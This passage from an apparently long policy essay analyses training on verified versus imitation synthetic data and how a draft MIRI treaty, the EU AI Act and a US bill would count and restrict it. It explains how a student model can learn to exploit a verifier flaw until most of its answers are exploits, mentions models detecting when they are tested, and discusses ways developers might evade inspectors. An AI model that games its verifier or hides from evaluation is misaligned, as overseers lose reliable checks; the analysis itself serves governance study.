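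| 397-billion-parameter model, no extra training | 0.358 | 0.404 |

The student overtook a model about a hundred times its size. It had not merely learned the peculiarities of Kimi, which wrote the practice questions, chose among them and supplied the reward. The student's improvement was slightly larger when graded by GPT-5, which had no part in the training, than when graded by Kimi (0.161 against 0.148).

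But both graders are language models, which share many errors. If both overrate confident, well-organised answers, as the crowd workers in the 2023 imitation study did, marks from lawyers would reveal it, but the second model's grades wouldn't.

A third experiment used mathematics and physics problems, where the judge only has to compare the student's answer with a reference. Accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 50.4% to 51.5%, a far smaller gain than in law, where the judge had more discretion. This gives some reason for caution about the legal gains, but it doesn't prove that they are inflated, because the student was already good at mathematics and physics problems and had less room to improve.

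### What decides whether a student can pass its teacher

How accurate a verifier must be depends on what the student is supposed to gain. A rough filter can raise single-attempt accuracy, as the eigenvalue experiment showed. To teach a student problems that its teacher almost never solves, the verifier must accept wrong answers less often than the teacher finds right ones. If the teacher solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a test suite that passes one wrong program in 100 isn't nearly accurate enough. Developers can estimate how many accepted answers are wrong by checking a sample by hand, but they need to draw it from the hardest problems, because a random sample would consist mostly of easy ones, where the filter works well.

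Training can also raise the verifier's false-positive rate. Suppose that on one problem a teacher writes a right answer once in 10,000 attempts and exploits a flaw in the verifier once in 1,000. Both kinds of answer pass, so the exploit makes up 91% of the filtered data. A student that matched this data exactly would use the exploit in 91% of its attempts, up from 0.1% for the teacher, and the verifier would accept every wrong answer the student gave. Developers could miss such a flaw when they first tested the verifier, because the teacher exploits it so rarely. Random verifier errors don't spread like this, because the student can't learn to cause them.

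The source of the verifier's standard limits how far repeated training can improve a student. A judging model's standard comes from its own training. If the result for linear regression carries over to language models, a student trained repeatedly against one judge will eventually match that judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The student may still end up far better than its teacher, since a judge can be much more accurate than the student. To surpass the judge as well, the student needs a check that doesn't depend on the judge, such as a proof, a program run on real data or a physical experiment.

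## How a draft treaty and EU rules classify synthetic data

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists "data generation" among the methods of frontier AI development. Neither the agreement nor the EU's AI rules distinguish imitation data from verified data. The EU rules count the computation used to generate data, but the draft agreement probably doesn't when generation happens separately from training.

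### Limits on training and limits on research

Article IV of the draft limits how much computation a training run may use, and Article VIII limits research into better methods. A developer who uses STaR exactly as published is training a model, so only Article IV applies. A developer who invents a better filter for STaR is doing research, and Article VIII could apply no matter how small the experiments are.

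Scher and colleagues want both limits because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP four years from now could achieve what takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP today. They also worry about sudden jumps, for example from a method that makes much better use of inference (running a trained model) or fine-tuning. Verified data fits that description well, because it uses inference to improve fine-tuning.

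Article IV has three thresholds:

| Threshold | FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10^22 | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only whitelisted techniques |
| Strict post-training | 10^23 | Further training of an already trained model is banned |
| Strict | 10^24 | All training is banned |

Nobody needs approval below 10^22 FLOP. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so the 10^23 FLOP limit applies to it. The Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement, can make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

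The same agency keeps the whitelist. In principle, it could approve copying a teacher and leave out training on a model's own verified answers, but the draft doesn't require it to. Inspectors would also struggle to distinguish the two methods using the training code, training data and FLOP estimate that the developer must hand over. Developers filter the answers before training starts, so the same code can train on filtered or unfiltered answers.

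### Where the definitions mention synthetic data

Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" by a long list of examples, including model designs, reinforcement learning algorithms, "data curation" and "data generation". The definition excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

Getting answers from a teacher is data generation, and throwing away the ones a verifier rejects is presumably data curation. Verified data therefore involves two of the listed methods, while imitation data may involve only one, but this makes no legal difference.

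The same article defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters. Its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play or curriculum training". AlphaProof's main training and DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning qualify. STaR's fine-tuning is also covered, although "self-play" may not describe STaR because it has no opponent. It is less clear whether the computation STaR uses to write answers also counts towards the thresholds.

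### A run that crosses the line only if generation counts

Suppose a developer uses an existing 32-billion-parameter model to attempt 1 million problems, 64 times each. Attempts average 2,000 tokens, and the verifier accepts 20% of them. The developer then trains the model once on the accepted answers.

By the usual rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training on a token takes about 6, because the computer also has to work backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. The costs are then:

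- Tokens written: 1,000,000 × 64 × 2,000 = 1.28 × 10^11
- Generation: 2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.28 × 10^11) = 8.2 × 10^21 FLOP
- Training: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 0.2 × (1.28 × 10^11) = 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP
- Total: 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

This leaves out some smaller uses of compute, such as reading the problems and running the verifier. Training alone uses about half of the Monitored Threshold. With generation included, the run is over the threshold and needs the inspectors' approval.

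Generating the answers in a low-precision number format, a common way to save money, wouldn't reduce the count, because Article II requires developers to count the actual operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

The gap between the two ways of counting grows as problems get harder. If the verifier accepts a share a of the answers, generation takes 1/(3a) times as much compute as training. That is 1.7 times at 20%, 33 times at 1% and 333 times at 0.1%. A developer could use 10^24 FLOP for generation with this model, keep one answer in a thousand, and need only 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train on the answers it kept. A student has the most room to exceed its teacher on these harder problems, provided the verifier is accurate enough.

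GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, learns from rejected answers as well as accepted ones. If it trained once on all 64 million attempts in the example, training alone would use 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, so the run would need approval under either way of counting. A developer who wanted to avoid inspectors would have a reason to prefer rejection sampling.

### Does the draft count sampling outside the training loop?

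Read literally, the draft treaty probably doesn't count generating synthetic data as a training run if the generation ends before training begins, because writing answers doesn't optimize any parameters. Generation looks more like prompting, which Article II explicitly excludes from the methods used to create frontier models.

The plan for monitoring chips supports the same reading. It starts by separating inference on existing models from the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues intend data centres to keep running old models, which is what a data centre generating millions of mathematical solutions would be doing. They acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on inference would be more invasive.

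The other reading is defensible. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are part of the process that updates it, so the compute they use should count. It would be odd if the same computation stopped counting when a developer moved it into a separate program and saved the results to a file. Article I also commits governments not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and generating a large verified dataset for a frontier model might be one. But that clause is too vague for a developer to know whether a particular run needs approval.

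STaR falls between these cases because it alternates generation and training over many rounds, and Article II doesn't settle whether those rounds count as a single training run. Three rounds of the example would use 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP for training alone, which would need approval as a single run but not as three separate ones. STaR retrains the original model each round and carries over only data, which favours treating the rounds as separate, while the phrase "iterative self-play" favours treating them as one.

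The limit on unmonitored hardware would not prevent the run either. Chip clusters may stay outside monitored facilities if their combined capacity is at most that of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. At full speed, 16 H100s could do all the generation and training for one round of the example in under ten days. Real workloads run well below full speed, so several weeks is more realistic.

Under Article II, unauthorized AI development that breaks the Article IV limits is assumed to be aimed at creating superintelligence. A disagreement over the count could therefore lead the United States and China to accuse each other of trying to create it, over a run that one side had honestly recorded as 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP and the other calculated as 1.3 × 10^22.

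### Two versions of the research restrictions

A companion version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII* restricts research on:

1. improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make models more capable or make AI development, deployment or use more efficient,
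2. training methods that are distributed, decentralized or designed for consumer hardware,
3. kinds of AI other than machine learning,
4. better manufacturing of AI chips, and
5. better designs for AI chips.

Synthetic data belongs to the first category. Under the definition in Article II, a new way of generating or filtering data is restricted if it improves capability or efficiency. Verified data can improve capability. Research on copying a teacher model also qualifies because it can improve efficiency, since on-policy distillation can take far less compute than reinforcement learning.

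An international agency would then classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or banned. The article gives no test for choosing between them, so the agency could treat verified data more strictly than imitation data, or the reverse. The prohibition on banned research also covers funding, teaching and publishing it, so if the agency had classified STaR as banned, Zelikman and colleagues could not have published their algorithm.

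The website's article has no exemption for work on a particular application. The version in the paper by Scher and colleagues is narrower. They describe its restrictions as aimed at more capable general models, with explicit exemptions for safe, application-specific work such as self-driving cars. The paper's restrictions also start with certain research related to machine learning and may later extend to other kinds of AI, which the website's article restricts from the beginning.

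These differences do not depend on how the data is checked. The carve-out would treat a self-driving project the same whether it trained on a stronger model's unchecked outputs or on manoeuvres that had passed a check in a simulator.

The agreement also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, where Scher and colleagues describe the same combination of limits on the scale of training and on dangerous research. Their abstract doesn't mention synthetic data. If the agreement came into force, the boundaries of restricted research could still change quickly. When waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could change them immediately, and the change could stand for thirty days before the United States and China had to approve it.

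### The draft applied to the earlier cases

The table applies the draft to the main systems as if it had been in force when developers built them. Entries in italics are interpretation. The others follow from the draft's text and either published figures or the rough estimates explained below.

| System | Training data | Article IV | Article VIII, website | Research limits, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
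| STaR | Verified by an answer key | Fine-tuning far below 10^22 FLOP, no approval | *Restricted* | *Restricted, as a method for general models* |
| AlphaGeometry | *Hard to classify*, since the engine writes only valid steps | Far below 10^22 FLOP, no approval | *Restricted, including the engine* | *Possibly exempt as a narrow system* |
| AlphaProof | Verified by Lean | *Probably banned*, at roughly 10^25 FLOP | *Restricted* | *Unclear* |
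| DeepSeek-R1 | Mostly verified by keys and tests | Banned, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP | *Restricted* | *Restricted* |
| 32-billion-parameter student of R1 | R1's answers, mostly verified | *Probably below 10^22 FLOP, no approval* | *Restricted only if the copying method is new* | *Restricted only if the copying method is new* |

STaR's fine-tuning used very little compute. Even a hundred passes over a million tokens would take under 4 × 10^18 FLOP for a model of GPT-J's size. AlphaGeometry's language model has 151 million parameters, so one pass over its 100 million proofs would take less than 10^20 FLOP even at 1,000 tokens per proof. The deduction engine did far more of the work in generating those proofs, but the thresholds weren't written for that kind of computation.

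The two versions of the research restrictions differ most in how they treat that engine. The website's version would restrict work to improve it, even if nobody trained a model on the results, because it is a kind of AI other than machine learning. The paper's version may well exempt that work, because the engine can only do plane geometry.

AlphaProof is less obviously exempt. It only proves theorems, but its method of learning from machine-checked proofs applies to much of mathematics, and general models can use it as a tool. Its training compute would probably rule it out anyway, since even a fifth of the table's rough estimate would exceed the Strict Threshold. Kripner and Straka's small rebuild used about 10^21 FLOP, so the same type of training loop could run without approval at a small scale.

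AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because the system trains while it works on a problem. According to a note on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It*, the development of AlphaGo, a Go program from 2016, doesn't fit neatly into the modern division between pretraining, post-training and inference either.

Which limit applies to R1 depends on whether its starting model, DeepSeek-V3, already existed when the agreement took effect. A company that started from nothing would break the 10^24 FLOP limit during pretraining, since Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If DeepSeek-V3 already existed, only the further training would count, against the limit of 10^23 FLOP. The totals for R1 and DeepSeek-V3 differ by 10^24 FLOP, which suggests that the further training would also be over the limit, but both figures are rounded.

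Copying R1 takes much less compute than making it. If the 800,000 examples that its students trained on averaged 10,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and six passes would still stay under the Monitored Threshold. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models whose weights are already public. The agreement would therefore prevent a company from making another R1 but let anyone copy much of R1's mathematical ability into a smaller model without telling an inspector.

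### The EU rule

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, also sets a threshold for training computation. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing the model's risks, but may still train and sell it.

The Act is clearer than the draft agreement about what to count. Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, says the total covers activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models also count synthetic data generation. The developer in the example would therefore add 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to the model's total rather than 4.9 × 10^21, whether or not the answers were written inside the training loop.

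The natural reading of the recital is that all 64 attempts count, because it refers to the activity of generating data rather than to the data that is kept, and nobody can obtain the accepted answers without also producing the rejected ones. In the example, four-fifths of the answers are rejected and never reach the student. If only the generation of accepted answers counted, it would add 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, for a total of 6.6 × 10^21.

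A public dataset that somebody else generated is harder to classify. Its makers may have had another model in mind, or none, so their computation was not obviously intended to enhance the model that later trains on the data. That computation might also be impossible to trace. But excluding it would let two companies with identical training data report very different totals, if one generated the data and the other downloaded it. The word "intended" is similarly hard to apply to answers that a company generated for paying customers and later reused for training.

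The EU rule doesn't mention verifiers, but it counts more computation for verified data because it includes the generation of rejected answers. If the teacher and student are the same size, training on unfiltered teacher output takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each training token, 2 to generate the token and 6 to train on it. If the verifier accepts only 1% of answers, the total rises to about 206, because the teacher generates a hundred tokens for each one used in training. The rule then counts about 26 times as much computation for the same amount of training data.

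Counting generation hardly matters in the example, where the whole run adds about 0.1% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It makes a difference only to developers who are already near that threshold or who generate data on an enormous scale. The same rule would bring far more runs under inspection if it were applied to the draft agreement's threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

### The US superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, instead defines what it bans mainly by what an AI system can do. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie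 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The sponsors' summary doesn't mention training data. Training a model on its own verified answers would apparently matter only through the abilities it produced, although the pause could stop such training along with other advanced development.

The definition could also apply indirectly, because it covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed capabilities. R1-Zero improved greatly in a single run of reinforcement learning, without new pretraining. If a similar run could take a future model past the human level, a prosecutor might argue that the model was already illegal before anyone trained it further. Whether such a run counts as an easy modification would depend on its cost and how easily others could repeat it.

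The bill would also ban any system that has one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Kimi-K2.6 arguably automated part of that work when it wrote and graded practice questions in the Autodata experiments. The sponsors say today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. If so, the bill would ban them whether or not they had trained on their own answers.

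Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. According to Reason, the existing bill uses the term once and never defines it. A narrower law would need a definition. A broad definition could cover even STaR, but one that required the AI to design its own training would exclude it, because people chose the questions, the answer key and the algorithm.

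## Whether definitions of restricted research should separate the two

A law that treated verified and imitation data differently would have to sort real projects into one kind or the other. The main cases differ in almost everything that a definition might use:

| Case | Source of problems | Generator | Verifier | Breadth | Did the student exceed its teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT imitators, 2023 | Mostly conversations that people posted online | ChatGPT | None | General | No |
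| STaR | Questions with known answers | Earlier version of the student | Answer key | One type of question at a time | Yes, on a single attempt |
| AlphaGeometry | Random diagrams | Deduction engine | The same engine | Plane geometry | Only when working with the engine |
| AlphaProof | About a million human problems in machine translation | Earlier version of the student | Lean | Much of mathematics | Yes, on problems that had defeated the earlier version |
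| R1-Zero | Questions with answer keys or tests | Earlier version of the student | Keys and tests | General model, practising on checkable subjects | Yes, on a single attempt (wider reach disputed) |
| 32-billion-parameter student of R1 | Mostly reasoning questions | R1 | Mostly answer keys | General | No |
| Autodata, legal version | Kimi-K2.6, working from court opinions | Earlier version of the student | Kimi-K2.6 | Law | Yes, according to other models |

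R1's student is hard to classify because its data is mostly verified but also came from a much stronger model. Whether anyone checked the data is a separate question from whether the teacher was stronger. Concerns about copying mostly involve stronger teachers, while concerns about self-improvement involve models that improve without one.

### Lines that others have drawn

A published proposal to regulate verified and imitation data differently is hard to find. The nearest is a legal paper, *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026), which sorts synthetic data by how it relies on assumptions about the real world. Transformed data alters real records, for example by shifting patients' ages slightly to protect their privacy. Augmented data adds artificial examples to a real collection. Simulated data comes almost entirely from background knowledge, such as the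 rules of a game or the law of gravity, and can be reliable even if nobody collected any data.

Under Cofone and colleagues' scheme, AlphaGeometry's proofs would count as simulated data. A verifier also builds in an assumption about what is true, so applying the scheme comes close to assessing how good the verifier is. But they designed it with privacy, data quality and competition in mind, and a model that becomes too capable is a different kind of risk.

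The AI industry classifies distillation by whether it is permitted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorized distillation from adversarial distillation. Congress is moving in the same direction with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which aims to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed American models. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) calls the bill a good vehicle but says it defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Under a rule like that, restrictions depend on who requested the answers and on what terms, regardless of whether the answers were filtered.

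### Five possible definitions

The following wordings are illustrations for comparison and don't come from any of these texts:

1. One rule for all generated data: "This agreement restricts research that improves how machines generate training data, or how anyone selects from what they generate."
2. A stricter rule for verified data: "This agreement bans research on training with machine-generated answers if a check independent of the teacher decides which answers become more probable, and requires monitoring of all other such research."
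3. A rule based on measured gain: "This agreement restricts any training method whose student beats its original teacher by more than five percentage points on the inspectors' test, with one attempt per problem."
4. Controls on supplies: "Anyone who supplies a developer of general-purpose models with a grader, problem set or training environment made for training AI needs a licence."
5. An exemption by domain: "Restrictions on data generation do not apply to research that serves one named application and does not improve general-purpose models."

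Suppose each method was new when the rule took effect. The results would be roughly these:

| Case | All generated data | Verified data | Measured gain | Supplies | Domain exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT imitators | Restricted | Monitored | Not covered | Not covered | Not exempt |
| STaR | Restricted | Banned | Restricted | Licence for the question sets | Not exempt |
| AlphaGeometry | Restricted | Monitored | Unclear | Not covered | Exempt |
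| AlphaProof | Restricted | Banned | Probably restricted | Not covered if made in-house | Unclear |
| R1-Zero | Restricted | Banned | Restricted | Licence for outside problem sets | Not exempt |
| Student of R1 | Restricted | Banned | Not covered | Not covered | Not exempt |

The rule for all generated data is the easiest to apply because nobody has to decide what counts as a verifier, but its breadth is a drawback. It would restrict a hospital's research into disguising patient records, if the records were meant for training a diagnostic model, and work on the simulator used to train OpenAI's robot hand. A narrower rule that covered only generation would leave out research on verifiers, which don't generate data.

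The rule for verified data needs its odd phrase about probability because a ban on training with accepted answers alone might miss GRPO, which also learns from rejected ones. Even with that phrase, the rule is too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. It restricts AlphaGeometry less because no independent check sorts its proofs, even though the system is close to gold-medal level. It also bans research on methods like the one that produced R1's student, which never matched its teacher.

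The same rule would ban much safety training, including R1's last training stage, because a judging model that rewards harmless answers counts as an independent check. A developer could avoid the ban by having the teacher grade its own answers, but this would probably make the student less accurate without making anyone safer.

Under a rule based on measured gain, inspectors test the outcome directly. R1-Zero's gain on the AIME 2024 problems was far above the threshold, while the student of R1 scored below its teacher. But the result depends on how inspectors set the test. If they allowed hundreds of attempts per problem instead of one, many models trained by RLVR would show no gain over their base models, which is the subject of the pass@k dispute. AlphaGeometry's language model can't prove olympiad problems without the symbolic engine, so its status under the rule depends on whether the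 engine counts as part of the student.

This rule would probably also restrict OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, even though they were meant to study how people might supervise more capable AI. The word "original" prevents a developer from gaining four points a round, and so 24 points in six rounds, without crossing the threshold. But a developer could still evade the rule by mixing in a few answers from a stronger model and naming that model as the teacher. Inspectors also can't measure a gain until somebody has invented the method and trained a model with it.

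Controls on supplies extend a suggestion in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce limits like those in the draft treaty. The paper proposes securing data that advances AI capabilities, such as high-quality environments for reinforcement learning. But large companies can make their own data, as Google DeepMind did when it translated AlphaProof's training problems, so a licence would burden a small developer who downloads a problem set more than a large one that builds it.

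General-purpose models can also act as verifiers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against marking schemes to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Controlling such verifiers would mean controlling access to chatbots.

An exemption by domain has the most support in existing proposals. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, if it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also favours targeting research on general capabilities and would permit some training in narrow, safe domains.

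This exemption works well for AlphaGeometry and the robot hand. "Scientific discovery" is harder to limit, since it could cover AlphaProof and perhaps any model that does mathematics. Methods also spread between fields. Expert iteration, which inspired STaR, began as a way to play Hex, so it would have been exempt.

None of the five wordings sorts the cases by how much they could advance the strongest models. The most workable combination is probably the rule for all generated data plus the domain exemption, since neither requires identifying the verifier.

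### Why verified data might deserve a stricter rule

The developer of the strongest model has nothing better to copy, so imitation data mostly helps those who are behind. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said foreign developers who copy American models can't replicate those models' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic reports that the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half of its copying traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

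A company that relies on copying in this way advances when the leader does. If a treaty stopped the leaders, copying could bring others up to about the leaders' level, but would then mostly stop producing improvements. Training on verified data could keep improving models past that level, as long as the verifier stayed accurate and there was a supply of new problems.

A separate rule would also restrict less research. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers, which does little to advance the frontier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that broad restrictions on AI development would give up potential benefits. Those benefits are a reason to accept some difficulty in drafting a narrower rule.

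### Why the distinction might not hold

One project can use both kinds of data. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says the aim of such campaigns is to obtain either answers for direct training or tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. In the second case, the stronger model supplies the problems, and perhaps the grading, while the student learns from its own attempts. A lawyer could classify this as either copying or self-improvement.

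Supporters of a separate rule can answer that any project with a verifier should fall under the stricter one. But because RLVR is now common, the stricter rule would cover nearly every serious developer, and the lighter one would apply mainly to projects that few people worry about. That may satisfy someone who wants to spare small projects, but it wouldn't distinguish among serious developers.

Imitation data can also produce a student better than its teacher, as happened with the chess models. This objection is weaker, because developers probably can't repeat such gains indefinitely, and a rule can still work if its exceptions stay small.

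Diffusion is harder to dismiss, because some governments care less about how capable the best model is than about who has capable models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. In an advisory quoted by CyberScoop, US security agencies describe copying as the core of Chinese companies' AI strategy. For a government with this view, a lighter rule for imitation data would exempt the copying it most wants to stop. Diffusion also matters for a treaty against superintelligence, because every additional party with a near-frontier model could use it to start a round of verified training.

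A definition of restricted research is a poor tool against copying, however, because someone who copies a model by a published method isn't doing research. Stopping them requires controls on access, such as the detection systems and account checks that Anthropic has strengthened, or sanctions like those in the House bill described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. A treaty could combine a light research rule for imitation data with strict rules on access.

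Verifiers also have uses that almost everyone supports. Programmers rely on test suites and proof checkers to find faults before releasing software, and safety researchers may need the same tools. Finke considers several conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, including progress on AI with provable guarantees. One approach is to extract an algorithm from a trained network and then prove that the algorithm meets safety requirements. A treaty that banned research on verified data could therefore prevent one of the conditions for relaxing it from being met.

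A narrower ban could apply to training on a verifier's output but not to work on the verifier. That would allow someone to improve Lean, but not to train a model to write Lean proofs about the safety of other software. The second project uses the same training loop as AlphaProof, so a definition could exempt it only on the basis of its purpose.

### What inspectors could see

Scher lists 28 ways to enforce a treaty banning research, from whistleblowers to resident auditors, but takes no position on which research to ban. One way is to log and review training data. Because improvements in data are hard to define, Scher suggests that a treaty might instead limit the amount of AI-generated data, the models that may generate it or the subjects it covers. Inspectors could enforce these limits partly with software that detects AI-written text.

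Such software can't separate verified data from imitation data, because a machine wrote both. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) offers ways to tell whether someone trained a classifier or text generator on a language model's output, without seeing the training. Like the software, these methods look for machine-generated data and don't test whether anyone filtered it.

The answers that a developer keeps may not show whether they were filtered either. A training file in which 99% of the answers are correct could come from a teacher that is right 99% of the time, without any filter. It could also come from a teacher that is right only 20% of the time, with a verifier that accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in 400. The rejected answers would be evidence of filtering, but they aren't in the file.

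An inspector could learn more by running the teacher again. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors rerun work that a data centre has declared. If the teacher answers 20 of 100 sampled questions correctly, and the file has correct answers to 99 of them, someone has selected the answers. In practice the gap would be smaller, because a filtered file contains only questions that the teacher solved at least once, which tend to be easier. The test fails if the developer names the wrong teacher, and inspectors need their own verifier to mark the new answers.

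Limits on the amount of synthetic data could push developers towards more filtering. Suppose a developer's model writes 64 million answers, of which 12.8 million are correct. If the law allows only one million in the training set, the developer's sensible response is to keep only the best one in 64. Counting every generated answer would remove this incentive, much as the EU's rule counts the computation used to generate them.

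Restricting which models can be used as teachers would limit copying more than self-training. A government could approve a list of older teachers that are safe to copy. But in STaR and R1-Zero, the teacher is an earlier version of the student. To restrict these methods, the law would have to forbid training a model on its own outputs, and two developers could get around that by exchanging models and training on each other's accepted answers.

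Limits on subject matter are probably the easiest to check. Scher mentions a possible rule capping computer code at 5% of training data to keep models from automating AI research. Since mathematics and programming have some of the strictest verifiers, limits on those two subjects would restrict much verified data without anyone having to identify which data was verified, but they would restrict textbooks and human-written code just as much.

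Scher also proposes using AI to review developers' code and report only possible violations, so that trade secrets stay private. This would suit RLVR, where the program that assigns rewards is part of the training loop. Rejection sampling is easier to hide, because the filter may have run weeks earlier on another computer. Proof checkers and test suites can also run on ordinary processors, which AI chip monitoring wouldn't cover. Software companies also routinely run tests for legitimate reasons.

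Records from before the filtering would show what happened. An inspector would want

- every attempt, including the rejected ones, with the question and the version of the model that wrote it,
- the verifier's code and its decision on each attempt, and
- a list showing which attempts went into each training file.

Storing the 64 million answers in the example would be easy. At 2,000 tokens each and about four bytes per token, they take up roughly 500 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. Keeping the records organized would be more work. *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025) found that practitioners typically alternate between generating and checking data over many rounds, so their datasets change constantly. The paper leaves open how they should record rejected examples and revisions to prompts.

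A dishonest developer could delete the answers that failed the check. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's code for later audit, and the same idea could apply to generated answers. If developers had to register a digital fingerprint of each answer before checking it, they couldn't later deny generating the rejected ones. Inspectors could also compare the files with the computation the chips had done. If the chips generated 128 billion tokens and the training file held 26 billion, the developer would have to explain what happened to the rest.

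Even then, some data would go unchecked. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data as checkable by inspectors, but not necessarily a rule on all of it, because a developer could break that rule with a small amount of computation. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the unchecked tenth would be a trillion tokens. The 800,000 examples used to train R1's students would total only 8 billion tokens if they averaged 10,000 each.

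Requiring companies to keep records therefore seems practical if they declare their work and mostly obey the law, but it would do little about a secret project.

### How little computation new methods need

Secret projects can be small. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation needed to develop 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more total computation than it took to train GPT-2. Nine needed almost no computation. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Under the draft treaty, anyone could run those experiments 200 times before reaching the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

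The study left out everything that happens after pretraining, so it doesn't measure reinforcement learning or most methods of training on verified data. Barnett thinks experiments on those later stages may need less computation, at least for now, and the known cases are consistent with this. Even a high estimate of the computation for STaR's fine-tuning is a tenth of the figure for the transformer, and Kripner and Straka's small rebuild of AlphaProof also stayed well below the Monitored Threshold.

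Some evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Barnett counted only published experiments, and including failed attempts would raise the totals. The computation used for the more demanding innovations has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trends continued, the median innovation would need hardware equivalent to around 1,000 H100s by 2028, far above the 16 that the draft leaves unmonitored.

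Scher expects many small discoveries to become detectable when someone tries to use them. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret project would want to test its ideas in a large data centre. Inspectors there could review each training run for unfamiliar methods. Verified data weakens this defence because the new idea may lie entirely in how someone made the dataset. The code that trains on the dataset in the large data centre can be years old and familiar to every inspector.

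Inspectors could instead test finished models for improvements that nobody can explain. Scher includes this option but warns that the results could justify only further investigation. Researchers can't yet predict well what abilities a given training process will produce, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

### The case against restricting research at all

These difficulties give opponents of research restrictions a strong practical argument. If a few chips are enough for this research, secret laboratories will continue after honest ones stop, and finding the secret ones means watching individual people. Scher considers employee-monitoring software, polygraphs and sting operations, among other measures, and warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) concede in *Technical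 Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that measures like these would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI development.

The objection is also one of principle, because the draft treaty would forbid even teaching banned methods. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite a US law that makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone creates it. They acknowledge that it is unresolved whether the law is constitutional when private individuals create the information.

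Vague rules also deter harmless work. A researcher who designs a better filter can't know in advance whether it will raise a model's score by one point or twenty. Scher admits that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. Cautious universities might avoid the whole subject, including its uses in mathematics and software security, while determined violators continued the work.

Supporters reply that a law can achieve a lot without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's progress at the current rate would take ten to a hundred years, a long delay even with a fair amount of cheating. But this argument holds only while research depends on many skilled people. Scher also expects AI systems to do a substantial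 share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect. A few people with a capable model and hidden chips could then do the work of many researchers who had quit.
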